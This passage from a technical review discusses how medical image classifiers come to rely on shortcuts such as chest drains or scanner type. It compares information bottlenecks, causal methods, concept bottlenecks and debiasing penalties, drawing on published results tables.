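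Invariance also cannot remove a shortcut that is equally reliable at every training hospital. If all of them follow the same guideline on drains, the drain meets the invariance requirement, and a model that relies on it would also pass an external test at another hospital with that guideline.

### A penalty that increases reliance on the shortcut

Developers also use a simpler penalty, on the size of a model's weights, mainly to stop the model from memorising the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses how this penalty affects shortcuts in linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the input numbers. In this analysis, the label depends only on the true features and random noise, so a shortcut adds no information about the label beyond what the true features provide.

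Researchers measure reliance on a shortcut by replacing part of an image. For example, they put a truck in front of the blue background from an image of a boat, then measure how strongly the model still predicts "boat". Any remaining tendency to predict "boat" must come from the background.

Without a penalty, and with more training pictures than input numbers, the model's average reliance on the shortcut is zero. As the penalty grows, reliance first rises, then falls only when the penalty is so strong that the predictions hardly vary. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and under some conditions on the features, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test pictures is in the range where reliance is still rising.

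An invented example shows why. The label equals the disease feature, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with that feature but three times the standard deviation. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 for the disease feature and 0 for the shortcut. If we add the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error, the best weights change. A change of one standard deviation in the shortcut then moves the prediction by 0.51, while the same change in the disease feature moves it by 0.30. A feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so using it adds less to the penalty. If the penalty is 100 times as strong, both effects fall below 0.1 and the model's predictions barely vary.

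Conspicuous shortcuts such as drains may well have this advantage over faint lines. Bombari and Mondelli found that evening out the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs reduced a model's reliance on those backgrounds. They also proved that very wide networks with a fixed random first layer behave like linear regression with a penalty, even when the developer has not set a penalty.

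These results concern the size of a model's weights, not the information in its representation, so they do not contradict the theorem about the bottleneck. But they make it risky to assume that any penalty that simplifies a model will reduce its reliance on shortcuts, especially if the developer chooses the penalty's strength by ordinary test error.

### Simple rules, complex rules and the size of the dataset

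The information bottleneck does not account for how hard a feature is to find. Recording whether an X-ray shows a drain takes 1 bit, and so does recording whether it shows a lung edge, but a program probably has to be much more complex to find faint edges than to find drains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of shortcut learning based on the complexity of the rule a model learns.

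The account starts from a puzzle about sending labels. Two people have the same X-rays, but only one has the diagnoses and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a diagnostic rule and then sends whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the correct label a probability *p*, the correction takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is the usual training error for that image. For *N* images, the total is

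*L* + *N* × *e*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *e* is the average error per image. Marty and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to find the rule with the smallest total.

The size of the dataset then affects which rule a network learns. Let a simple rule have complexity *L*₁ and error *e*₁, and a complex but more accurate rule have complexity *L*₂ and error *e*₂. The totals are equal when *L*₁ + *N* × *e*₁ = *L*₂ + *N* × *e*₂, which gives

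*N* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

The complex rule has a smaller total than the simple one only when the number of images exceeds the extra complexity divided by the saving per image.

The following figures are invented, except for the drain's error of 0.81 bits, which is the error for a drain that matches the diagnosis in 75% of cases. The hospital-specific rule identifies the hospital where the image was taken, then applies the patterns learned about drains and patients there.

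| Rule | Complexity | Error per image | Total for 10,000 images | Total for 100,000 images | Total for 10 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 2,000 bits | 0.81 bits | 10,100 | 83,000 | 8,102,000 |
| Lung edge | 20,000 bits | 0.30 bits | 23,000 | 50,000 | 3,020,000 |
| Hospital-specific | 200,000 bits | 0.25 bits | 202,500 | 225,000 | 2,700,000 |

The lung-edge rule has a smaller total than the drain rule above 18,000 / 0.51, or about 35,000 images. The hospital-specific rule has a smaller total than the lung-edge rule above 180,000 / 0.05, or 3.6 million images. The rule with the smallest total relies on the disease only when the number of images is between these two values.

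A stronger shortcut raises the lower limit. If the drain matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases, its error would be 0.47 bits and the first crossover would move to about 106,000 images. If the edge agreed with the label in only 75% of cases, as in the counterexample to the bottleneck, its error would be 0.81 bits. The edge would then be more complex and less accurate than the drain, so more data from the same hospitals would never make it the better rule.

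Marty and colleagues tested the account on small pictures of handwritten digits, again asking whether the digit was below 5. They trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature among the test pictures. In one experiment, the digit determined the label, and the colour matched the label in 75% of pictures. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on the digit.

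The researchers designed another experiment so that networks would eventually rely less on the digit. They reversed 15% of the labels, so the digit could predict the label correctly at most 85% of the time. The pictures came from two environments in which colour had opposite meanings, so colour was useless by itself. But each picture also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, which was one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify a picture's environment and then use the colour to predict the label without error. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined as the networks learned the watermarks.

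To predict where the switches would occur, the researchers estimated the complexity of each rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra errors made before learning was complete. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. As the theory predicts, adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from the digit, and making the colour noisier led to an earlier switch to the digit. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change from one rule to another.

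The correlation is impressive but somewhat less surprising than it looks, because the complexity estimates also came from training networks. It shows that learning curves for single features predict how networks behave when the features compete. These curves would be difficult to obtain for X-rays, since nobody can shuffle lung edges among patients without changing anything else. The experiments also used small networks, with two hidden layers, and cleanly separate features.

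The upper limit is worrying for medicine. Marty and colleagues suggest that limited data can protect a model by preventing it from learning complex cues to the environment. That works only if the environment is hard to recognise, but the networks of Zech and colleagues and of Bender and colleagues recognised the hospital or the machine almost perfectly. If the hospital-specific rule in the invented example took 15,000 bits instead of 200,000, it would be both simpler and more accurate than the lung edge, and there would be no safe range.

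Pretraining could also shift the limits. Marty and colleagues argue that a network already trained on varied data can learn complex rules from fewer new examples, because it has learned part of their structure. This should help it learn the lung edge, but also help it recognise hospitals. Using more varied training environments is safer, because it weakens the average link between shortcut and label, so the model needs fewer images to learn the disease features.

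### Bottlenecks that use causal knowledge

Another approach is to put causes into the objective. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replaced the information that a representation carries about the target with the control that it gives over the target. Their method minimises

I(*X*;*Z*) − β I<sub>c</sub>(*Y* | do(*Z*)).

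The word "do" means that someone sets the variable instead of observing it. The second term is the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* when someone sets *Z*. Since *Z* is a summary of *X*, setting *Z* means choosing at random among the values of *X* that give that value of *Z*.

One simulation modeled how mutations at four positions in a mouse gene affect body mass. Mutations at the first two positions each increased mass a little and together increased it a lot, while a mutation at the third halved this extra effect. The fourth had no effect but still helped to predict mass, because it was more common in a lighter strain of mice (the confounder). An ordinary bottleneck did not capture the role of the third mutation and grouped some mice according to the fourth. The causal version found the correct grouping in 95% of runs.

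The method could adjust for strain because the data recorded each mouse's strain. It compares mice with different mutations within each strain, then averages the results, weighting each strain by its size. This technique, called backdoor adjustment, works only if the recorded variables account for all the confounding. The method could instead use results from real experiments on the mutations.

The method does not carry over directly to diagnosis from images. If someone edits an X-ray to remove the lung edge, the patient's lung stays collapsed. For a label that records the disease itself, therefore,

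P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = P(*Y*)

for every possible image. Setting the image gives no control over the disease, so the second term is zero for every representation. Only the penalty I(*X*;*Z*) remains, and an empty representation minimises it.

If the label is a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, editing the X-ray can change the label. The causal bottleneck would keep whatever influences the radiologist, which may include the drain. The method is better suited to questions such as which combination of treatments to give, and Simoes and colleagues do not propose it for diagnosis. Their largest test had only 16 possible inputs, and they leave continuous data such as images to future work.

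Javidian uses causal knowledge to restrict what the encoder receives. The method requires the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these variables are known, no other variable in the causal diagram adds information about the target. The method also assumes that the relationship between the target and its blanket is the same in the new data.

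A chest drain is a direct effect of a diagnosed pneumothorax. If a causal diagram does not separate the disease from its diagnosis, the disease's Markov blanket includes the drain along with the lung edge, and the encoder receives both. The assumption of a stable relationship then fails when another hospital treats patients differently. For example, the absence of a drain is evidence against a pneumothorax in an archive of treated patients, but not in patients who have yet to see a doctor.

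Javidian suggests using only a target's causes when its effects are unreliable. This would remove the drain but also the lung edge, leaving the model with facts such as whether the patient smokes. A diagram of causes and effects is therefore not enough for diagnosis, because someone also has to mark which effects arise in the body and which depend on decisions about care.

In the simulation where an unrestricted bottleneck did far worse than guessing the average, the misleading variables were noisy copies of a weighted sum of the target's causes, and the copies had the opposite sign in the new data. They added no information about the target beyond what the causes already provided. For linear models with bell-shaped data, Javidian's proof implies that an unrestricted bottleneck with unlimited data would give these variables no weight. The failure must have come from limited data or from approximations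 in the calculation, so a bottleneck can rely on a shortcut even when, in theory, it should rely on the true causes.

The restriction helped on real and more complex data, but not reliably. In a simulated network of 64 genetic variables and traits, the linear version of the method explained 57% of the variation in a trait after large changes to the data. A version with a neural network explained 12%, and an ordinary neural network did much worse than guessing the average. Javidian also tested the methods on measurements of ten signalling proteins in human immune cells, training on cells given one stimulus and testing on cells given another. The linear version explained 92% of the variation in one protein. Every method did worse than guessing the average for a second protein, Jnk, and the restricted neural network did much worse than the unrestricted one for a third, PKA.

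All these inputs were separate, named variables. A developer can't place a pixel in a causal diagram as a cause or an effect, so they would first have to extract the lung edge and the drain from the image. An encoder trained to extract them could introduce its own shortcuts.

### What has to come from outside the data

If all the data come from one archive, improving the bottleneck objective alone cannot solve this problem. In an archive where feature A agrees with the label in 75% of images and feature B in 90%, A could be the lung edge and B the drain, or the reverse. The objective depends only on how often each combination of features and label occurs, which is the same in both cases, so it selects the same feature in both. In one of them, that feature is the drain. A preference for simple rules adds a reason to choose one feature over the other, but the feature with the simpler rule is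 not necessarily the disease.

Developers can use data from several hospitals to distinguish the two worlds if the drain's reliability varies between hospitals and the lung edge's does not. They have to record which hospital each image came from and include both sick and healthy patients from every hospital. With data from only one hospital, they can use a causal diagram instead, if whoever draws it knows which features depend on treatment.

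The most direct help is to label the shortcut itself. If someone records which images contain a drain, the developers can resample the archive so that drains are equally common in sick and healthy patients. In the 75% and 90% example, the drain then carries no information about the label, while the edge still carries 0.19 bits, so the bottleneck selects the edge whenever β is above 5.3. But if the same patients also have monitor cables that nobody has recorded, a link between the cables and the label may remain.

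## Trials of information bottlenecks on medical images

Several research groups have built information bottlenecks into medical models and reported higher scores. Nearly all tested the models on images from the same collection as the training images, where shortcuts work as well as they did in training.

*SpurBreast* (2025) describes breast MRI datasets in which an irrelevant property, such as the scanner's magnetic field strength, correlates with the label. Networks trained on them reached about 100% accuracy on validation images within a few epochs (passes through the training data), but stayed at about 50% on the test images. A developer who compared two methods on the validation images would have found both nearly perfect and missed this failure. Some properties did less damage, and test accuracy with them stayed above 70%.

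### A bottleneck combined with a causal step

*Information Bottleneck-based Causal Attention for Multi-label Medical Image Recognition* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer for images that can show several diseases at once. For each disease, the network produces an attention map that weights every part of the image. The researchers assume that each map mixes the lesion, features linked to the disease only through a confounder, and noise unrelated to the disease.

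They use the bottleneck only to reduce the noise. They write that a bottleneck by itself "overly relies on label-related attention and ignores its causality". This agrees with the limits of Achille and Soatto's bound.

The bottleneck is much like that of Alemi and colleagues, except that it compresses the attention maps and uses a mixture of Gaussians, one for each disease. The penalty's weight was 0.001 throughout, so the trial cannot show how the strength of compression affects the result.

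A second step is meant to deal with the confounder. Backdoor adjustment, the technique that Simoes and colleagues used for the strains of mice, needs a record of the confounder, and here there was none. Cui and colleagues instead treat the network's attention heads as samples of possible attention maps and average their predictions. In their formula, each sample *a* has the weight

P(*a*) / P(*a* | *c*),

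where *c* is the confounder. One of the paper's reviewers complained that it did not clearly explain how the network carries out this step. Cui and colleagues replied that they set the weight to 1/*N* for each of the *N* samples.

This choice removes the confounder from the calculation. The ratio is the same for every sample only if the confounder has no influence on attention, in which case no adjustment is needed. If every attention head puts weight on a chest drain, their average does too. The last part of the method pulls the heads towards the compressed maps, but those maps can also contain the drain.

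The researchers tested the method on 2,208 retinal photographs with 20 possible labels and 3,865 colonoscopy images with four kinds of lesion. The table shows what each part of the method added. Average precision measures how well the network ranks the images for each disease, and recall is the share of all disease labels it found.

| Version | Retina: average precision | Retina: recall | Colon: average precision | Colon: recall |
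|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck or causal step | 72.8% | 63.2% | 75.3% | 64.6% |
| Bottleneck with a single curve | 73.3% | 68.4% | 76.1% | 65.6% |
| Bottleneck with one curve per disease | 72.6% | 69.8% | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| Same, with heads pulled towards its maps | 73.4% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 66.0% |

The large gain in recall on the retinal images overstates the improvement, because a network can detect more disease simply by labelling more images as positive. Cui and colleagues also report a score that combines recall with precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, and it rose only from 68.8% to 69.2%. Precision must therefore have fallen, from about 75% to 66%. The ranking of the images, which does not depend on the threshold for a positive label, improved by only 0.6 percentage points.

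The complete method beat the best earlier one by 5.0 points of average precision on the retinal images. But the version without a bottleneck or causal step beat that earlier method by 4.4 points, so most of the advantage came from the rest of the network. The test set was small, about 220 images for 20 labels, and the researchers give no range of error.

The researchers divided both collections at random, so any link between a shortcut and a label in the training images remained in the test images. The retinal photographs came from three sources, so training on two and testing on the third would have been a natural check. The published attention maps cover the lesions better than those of rival methods, but they come only from images that the network diagnosed correctly. Reliance on a shortcut is most likely to show in images where the shortcut leads to a wrong diagnosis.

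### Penalising what is left within each diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues, who object that a single penalty on total information does not control which information the encoder keeps, propose adding a second. They divide the information in the representation into two parts:

I(*Z*;*X*) = I(*Z*;*C*) + I(*Z*;*X*|*C*).

*C* is the class, which in diagnosis is normally the label. The first part distinguishes the classes. The second part is the information about the image that the representation still adds once the diagnosis is known. The new penalty targets this second part by giving each class its own reference curve and pulling the representations of that class's images towards the curve.

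In theory, this deals better with shortcuts. Once the diagnosis is known, the information that a representation holds about any feature of the image cannot exceed the second part. Unlike Achille and Soatto's bound, this limit does not require the feature to be independent of the diagnosis, so it also applies to features such as a chest drain.

Whether the penalty favours the disease depends on how reliably the visible signs of disease match the label. If the lung edge determines the label, a representation of the edge alone has zero entropy within each class. Adding a drain that matches the label in 90% of images raises this to 0.47 bits, so the penalty discourages recording the drain. But in Ahuja and colleagues' counterexample, the edge matches the label in only 75% of images. The entropy within each class is then 0.81 bits for the edge alone and 0.47 bits for the drain alone, so the new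 penalty would strengthen the preference for the drain.

A shortcut that matches the label perfectly, like the source of the images in the first COVID-19 datasets, does not vary within a class, so the new penalty has no effect on it. Zhang and colleagues recognise this, and it is one reason they also keep the ordinary penalty. The ordinary penalty limits how much information the representation holds, but it does not distinguish the source from the disease either.

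Their main medical test was to sort small microscope images of blood cells into eight types. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the eight types.

| Training images | No penalty | New penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,959 | 92.9% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 160 | 63.5% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| 32 | 45.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |

With 160 images, the new penalty alone produced nearly all of the gain. In a separate comparison, the two penalties scored 71.3%, while center loss, an older method that also draws images of the same class together, scored 68.9%. The gains were smaller when the networks had to outline blood vessels in retinal photographs, and the ordinary penalty alone did almost as well as both penalties combined.

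The compression worked. In one network trained on all the blood cell images, the spread within each cell type, relative to the distance between types, fell by about nine-tenths, but what the network discarded is unknown. The test images came from the same collection as the training images. A penalty that stops a network from memorising individual cells would also help most when there are few cells to train on, whether or not the data contain a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues caution that their theorem concerns the limits set by the penalties and does not guarantee that every trained model will hold less irrelevant information.

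### Keeping only a few pieces of the input

The numbers in a representation are hard to trace back to parts of the image. *Beyond Classification* (2026) uses the term "spatial collapse" for when a vision transformer compresses the evidence of a lesion into one overall representation that no longer corresponds to the lesion's location. The prediction may still be right. One way to avoid this collapse is to compress the input instead, by giving the model only a few pieces of the image.

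Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, applied this idea to patients with several kinds of data, such as a scan and a blood test. For each kind, a small network scores every patch, gene or measurement, and only the highest-scoring ones reach the encoder. An information penalty favours selections that vary less from patient to patient. The selected pieces also serve as the explanation of the diagnosis, since the rest of the model receives only these.

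The largest gain was on records of 751 COVID-19 patients, where the model had to separate severe cases from mild ones. It kept 30 of the 100 patches in each patient's CT image and 20 of 81 clinical measurements. It was 92.4% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model and 73.2% for an earlier bottleneck model. Always answering "mild" would have been right in 73% of cases. When the researchers replaced the learned selection with a random one, accuracy dropped to 80.3%, so it matters which pieces the model keeps.

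A wide gap between two bottleneck models suggests that compression alone does not explain the gain. A selection of patches can also perform well without being medically sound. The researchers chose the number of patches by reducing it until performance began to drop. If a drain improved accuracy on images like the training images, this procedure would leave enough patches to include it, since 30 are more than enough to show a tube.

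SMILE's hardest task was to recognise major depression from brain scans of 1,604 people in 25 cohorts. Its accuracy was 67.4%, against 63.6% for the next most accurate model, but two other bottleneck models ranked the participants better, with AUROCs of 77.7% and 82.2% against SMILE's 73.5%. The brain areas it selected were largely the same for depressed and healthy participants, and the researchers warn against treating them as signs of depression. If some cohorts had a higher proportion of depressed people than others, recognising the scanner would have helped the model predict depression, as it did with pneumonia. The main results don't include a test on a cohort left out of training.

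No published trial on medical images appears to have varied the strength of an information bottleneck and measured at each strength how much the model relies on a known shortcut. Such a trial could use the photoacoustic data of Bender and colleagues, who could set the correlation between machine and diagnosis as they liked, and would need little else. For now, the evidence that stronger compression reduces reliance on shortcuts comes from simulations, coloured digits and everyday photographs, and even there it is mixed.

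### Bottlenecks made of named findings

People can choose what passes through the bottleneck instead of using a training objective to determine it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named findings, called concepts, and then makes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. For pneumothorax, the list might include a visible lung edge and an absence of lung markings beyond it. The representation would not include a chest drain unless somebody added it to the list.

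Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested a model of this kind, KnoBo, on data in which the shortcut failed. They built it in three steps:

1. A language model read medical documents about the disease and turned them into questions about the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy patch in the lung).
2. For each question, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a separate collection of images with written reports. A language model read the reports to decide whether the finding was present.
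3. A weighted sum of the answers gave the diagnosis. A language model said in advance whether each finding should count for or against the disease, and a penalty discouraged weights that disagreed.

The researchers then assembled ten datasets, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions, in which all the positive training images came from one group and all the negative ones from another. The groups differed in, for example, sex, age or hospital. The researchers reversed this link in the test images. Ordinary networks scored over 63% lower on average on these tests than on images like their training images. On the reversed tests, KnoBo scored 41.8% higher than ordinary networks for X-rays and 22.9% higher for skin lesions, and it scored only slightly lower than they did on images like the training images.

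This is much stronger evidence about shortcuts than any of the trials above, but compression itself probably doesn't explain the result. KnoBo learned only the weights in its last step from the misleading data, in which sex or hospital predicted the disease. The information about which findings matter, what they look like, and whether they make the disease more or less likely came from other sources.

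The choice of findings could also reintroduce a shortcut. Medical articles on pneumothorax discuss chest drains at length, so a language model might well generate a question about them and correctly count a drain as evidence for the diagnosis. A treatment is more likely to appear on a list of findings than sex, age, race, body position or hospital, which were among the shortcuts tested. Someone would have to remove the questions that depend on decisions about care.

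### Extra information in the concepts

When a representation is restricted to a list of findings, each number is supposed to stand for one finding, but it can also carry other information. Suppose a network has to give a number above 0.5 when the lung edge is visible. It could give 0.90 for an edge with a drain and 0.80 for an edge without one. Both numbers correctly indicate a visible edge, but the final stage of the model can still use the difference between them to detect the drain.

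*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes this leakage to the training objective, which rewards each number for predicting its concept but never penalises it for carrying other information. In the extreme case, one number could encode the entire image. The named concepts also seldom determine the label completely, so the model gains accuracy by passing on other information that predicts the label.

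The researchers demonstrated this on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used the kinds of object in the pictures as concepts, but left out "airplane" and "bird". A model restricted to the remaining concepts should have been unsure whether an airplane was an animal or a vehicle, but the standard concept bottleneck model answered confidently.

To fix this, they penalize the information that each number holds about the image once its concept is known. The penalty has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' new one, with the concept in place of the diagnosis. In the example, it would push the network to give the same number for every visible edge, whether or not there is a drain.

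Almudévar and colleagues also varied the strength of this penalty and measured the leakage at each setting, though not on medical images. The table shows leakage as the share of uncertainty about the omitted features that the representation removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed, so lower is better.

| Model | Animals and vehicles | Simple 3D shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 33.5% | 45.5% | 10.7% |
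| Standard concept bottleneck | 34.7% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Weak penalty | 24.8% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Medium penalty | 19.1% | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Strong penalty | 11.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

On two of the three collections, the standard concept bottleneck leaked as much as a network with no concepts at all. The collection of faces most closely resembles the medical problem, because its task was to predict a person's gender and all the omitted features were correlated with gender. The weak penalty cut the leakage by more than half, but the stronger ones did no better and perhaps worse. The penalties lowered accuracy on the concepts by at most 0.7 points on faces and on a collection of birds.

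A concept can depend on a shortcut even if it leaks nothing. The penalty limits the information each number contains, but the network can still compute that number in any way that works on the training images. If most patients with a visible lung edge also have a drain, the network can learn to predict the edge by detecting the drain. KnoBo's classifiers could have the same problem, since they are trained on ordinary hospital images and reports.

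### Matching a model's reasons to radiologists'

One way to stop this is to specify which part of the image the model must base each answer on. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, with a model that classified lung nodules on CT scans and masses on mammograms as benign or malignant. Radiologists had outlined every nodule or mass and recorded six of its attributes, such as whether its margin was sharp.

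During training, the method searches for a small change to the image that would reverse the model's answer. The places where the image has to change are the ones on which the answer depends. If *x* is the original image, *x*\* the altered one and *m* a mask that is 1 inside the radiologist's outline and 0 outside, the penalty is the average size of

(*x*\* − *x*) × (1 − *m*),

which counts only changes outside the outline. Earlier methods penalised the model's sensitivity to each pixel. Liu and colleagues argue that this can go wrong when a shortcut and the real sign are correlated, and that an actual change of diagnosis is better evidence of what the model uses.

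The full model is also a concept bottleneck, which predicts the six attributes from the image and then the diagnosis from those attributes. The researchers apply the penalty at both stages. For the second stage, they estimate which attributes led to the radiologist's judgment of each patient, and the penalty is meant to make the model's diagnosis depend on the same ones.

To create a shortcut, the researchers put a "+" in the corner of every malignant training image and a "−" in the corner of every benign one. The symbols were random in the test images, so a model that read only the symbol would be right half the time. The "focus" columns give the share of the highlighted area in the model's saliency maps that lay inside the radiologists' outlines.

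| Method | Lung: accuracy | Lung: focus | Breast: accuracy | Breast: focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 53.5% | 6% | 59.2% | 14% |
| Alignment with outlines | 70.1% | 59% | 63.3% | 62% |
| Alignment with outlines and attributes | 72.2% | 75% | 65.6% | 81% |
| Model sees only the outlined area | 78.9% | 100% | 72.6% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the outlines, and the attributes added about two points of accuracy. The gain on lung nodules is real but may be smaller than it appears in the first row. Two rival methods scored 65.6% and 34.3%, which add up to almost 100%, as they would if one method called every nodule benign and the other called every nodule malignant. If so, the full method was only about seven points more accurate than always giving the more common answer.

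The planted symbol was also an easy test, since it was always in the corner and never inside an outline. Many real shortcuts extend into the outlined area. A chest drain often runs through the same pocket of air that a radiologist would outline as the pneumothorax, and the traces of a machine can be spread over the whole image. Outlines would also not have prevented the mistake in the glaucoma test by Sourget and colleagues, where the network correctly used the optic disc but based its prediction on the disc's size.

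Developers who already have outlines can also consider removing everything outside them, the method in the last row of the table. This was more accurate than the alignment penalty for both diseases, but it needs an outline for every new patient, so a radiologist or another program has to find the lesion first. Alignment needs outlines only during training, though Liu and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation.

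### Making the network smaller

Pruning, which deletes some of a trained network's weights to save memory and time, compresses the network instead of the representation, and there is no theoretical reason to expect it to spare the disease features. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, studied its effects on two large collections of chest X-rays in which a few findings are common and many are rare. Because pruning often leaves a network's overall performance nearly unchanged, they examined each disease separately and related how readily a pruned network "forgets" it to how common the disease is and which others it occurs with. Radiologists judged the X-rays on which the pruned and original networks disagreed to be of lower quality, harder to diagnose and more often wrongly labelled. The study did not test for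 shortcuts, but pruning could conceivably make a network depend more on a chest drain, which usually remains easy to see on a poor bedside X-ray where the edge of the lung is faint.

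## Trials that remove a known shortcut from the representation

An information bottleneck limits the total information in a representation. Developers who have recorded a particular shortcut for every training image can instead penalise only the information about that shortcut. Müller and Berens compared several such methods with each other and with rebalancing, which needs the same records but changes only the training data.

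### Separating the disease from the shortcut

In most of these methods, the encoder turns each image into four numbers and splits them into two pairs. One pair, *z*₁, goes to a head that predicts the disease. The other, *z*₂, goes to a head that predicts the shortcut, for example the patient's sex. Training minimises

½ (*E*₁ + *E*₂) + λ *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors of the two heads and *D* measures how strongly the pairs depend on each other. It may seem odd to teach a network to recognise the shortcut. But if *z*₂ contained only noise, it would be independent of *z*₁ whatever *z*₁ contained, and the penalty would achieve nothing. Once *z*₂ contains the patient's sex, *z*₁ can be independent of it only by leaving sex out.

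The methods differ in how they measure dependence. Distance correlation compares how far apart each pair of images in a batch is in *z*₁ and in *z*₂. If images that are far apart in one also tend to be far apart in the other, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are dependent. The measure is zero only when they are independent.

Mutual information is harder to calculate, so a separate network estimates it. This network learns to tell whether a pair of *z*₁ and *z*₂ came from the same image or from different images. The better it does this, the higher the estimate, and the encoder learns to lower that estimate. The estimate is a lower limit on the true value, so a weak estimator can miss some of the dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂.

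Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of *z*₁ and *z*₂ across the images. As Müller and Berens define it, it is zero whenever the two distributions match, even if *z*₁ and *z*₂ are dependent. For example, if *z*₂ were an exact copy of *z*₁, the discrepancy would be zero, although each would completely determine the other.

An adversarial method keeps a single representation. One head predicts the disease from it, and another, the adversary, predicts the shortcut. The encoder minimises the disease error minus λ times the adversary's error, so its loss falls when the adversary's error rises. To achieve this, training calculates how to change the encoder's weights to help the adversary, then changes them in the opposite direction. The encoder might meet this objective while still storing the shortcut in a form that a different classifier could detect.

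All the methods that penalise dependence on the shortcut also penalise encoding the disease when the disease and the shortcut are strongly linked in the training data. Suppose that half the patients are men, half are sick, and 95% are either sick men or healthy women. Disease and sex then share 0.71 bits of information, so the penalty applies even to an ideal encoder that records the disease perfectly and nothing else. Rebalancing removes this conflict by showing the network sick women and healthy men more often, until sex no longer predicts the disease.

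### A comparison on three collections

Müller and Berens used one dataset of handwritten digits and two of medical images. For the digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was stroke thickness. For chest X-rays from CheXpert, the task was to detect pleural effusion, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. For optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. The researchers created the shortcut in these scans by filtering a narrow band of detail out of some of them to imitate a scanner's noise.

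In every training set, the label and the shortcut matched in 95% of images. The researchers tested each network on the collection's original test images, on a balanced selection in which the shortcut was uncorrelated with the label, and on an inverted selection in which the two matched in 5% of images. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | X-ray, balanced | X-ray, inverted | Retina, balanced | Retina, inverted | Digits, inverted |
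|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 | 88 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Adversary | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 | 96 |
| Adversary with rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 97 | 92 | 96 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 | 92 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Mutual information with rebalancing | 86 | 84 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
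| Maximum mean discrepancy | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 | 91 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy with rebalancing | 82 | 77 | 97 | 93 | 97 |

On the inverted X-rays, the network with ordinary training scored slightly worse than chance. It was probably using a mixture of cues, because a network that recognised sex in 90% of images and ignored everything else would have scored only about 14%.

For the X-rays, rebalancing alone raised the score to 84%, which is indistinguishable from the best score of 85% because results varied by three to five points between runs. Distance correlation barely helped alone, but it matched the best score when combined with rebalancing. This may be because the penalty conflicts with the link between disease and shortcut in the training data, but that doesn't explain why mutual information worked so well without rebalancing.

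The more elaborate methods did better on the retinal scans. Rebalancing alone reached 90% on the inverted test, with a standard deviation of nine points between runs, while distance correlation with rebalancing reached 98% in every run. Rebalancing alone may have done worse because the network memorised the few images that break the link. When 95% of images follow the link, each exception has to appear 19 times as often as an ordinary image.

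The original retinal test would not have shown any of this. None of its scans had the planted filter, and every method, including ordinary training, scored 98% or 99%.

An agreement of 95% is high, but Müller and Berens point out that it was similarly high in the early COVID-19 collections. They also trained the networks at lower and higher levels of agreement. For the digits, no method did much better than ordinary training until the agreement exceeded 85%, and for the retinal scans the gains began at about 90%. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A chest drain that matches the diagnosis in 75% of images might therefore do less damage than the main results suggest, but how much less depends on how hard the disease is to see.

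Training on the X-rays took 2 minutes with rebalancing, 3 minutes with rebalancing and distance correlation, and 52 minutes with mutual information. Mutual information took the longest because the network that estimates it has to be retrained continually.

### Two numbers that still revealed the patient's sex

Müller and Berens also used the benchmark to test what remained in the representation. They tried to predict both the disease and the shortcut from the two numbers meant for the disease. Their nearest-neighbour classifier finds the 30 images with the most similar numbers and takes a majority vote of their labels. The table gives its accuracy on the balanced test images, where chance is 50%.

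| Method | Effusion | Patient's sex | Drusen | Planted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68 | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 76 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Adversary | 74 | 69 | 91 | 76 |
| Distance correlation | 71 | 76 | 88 | 77 |
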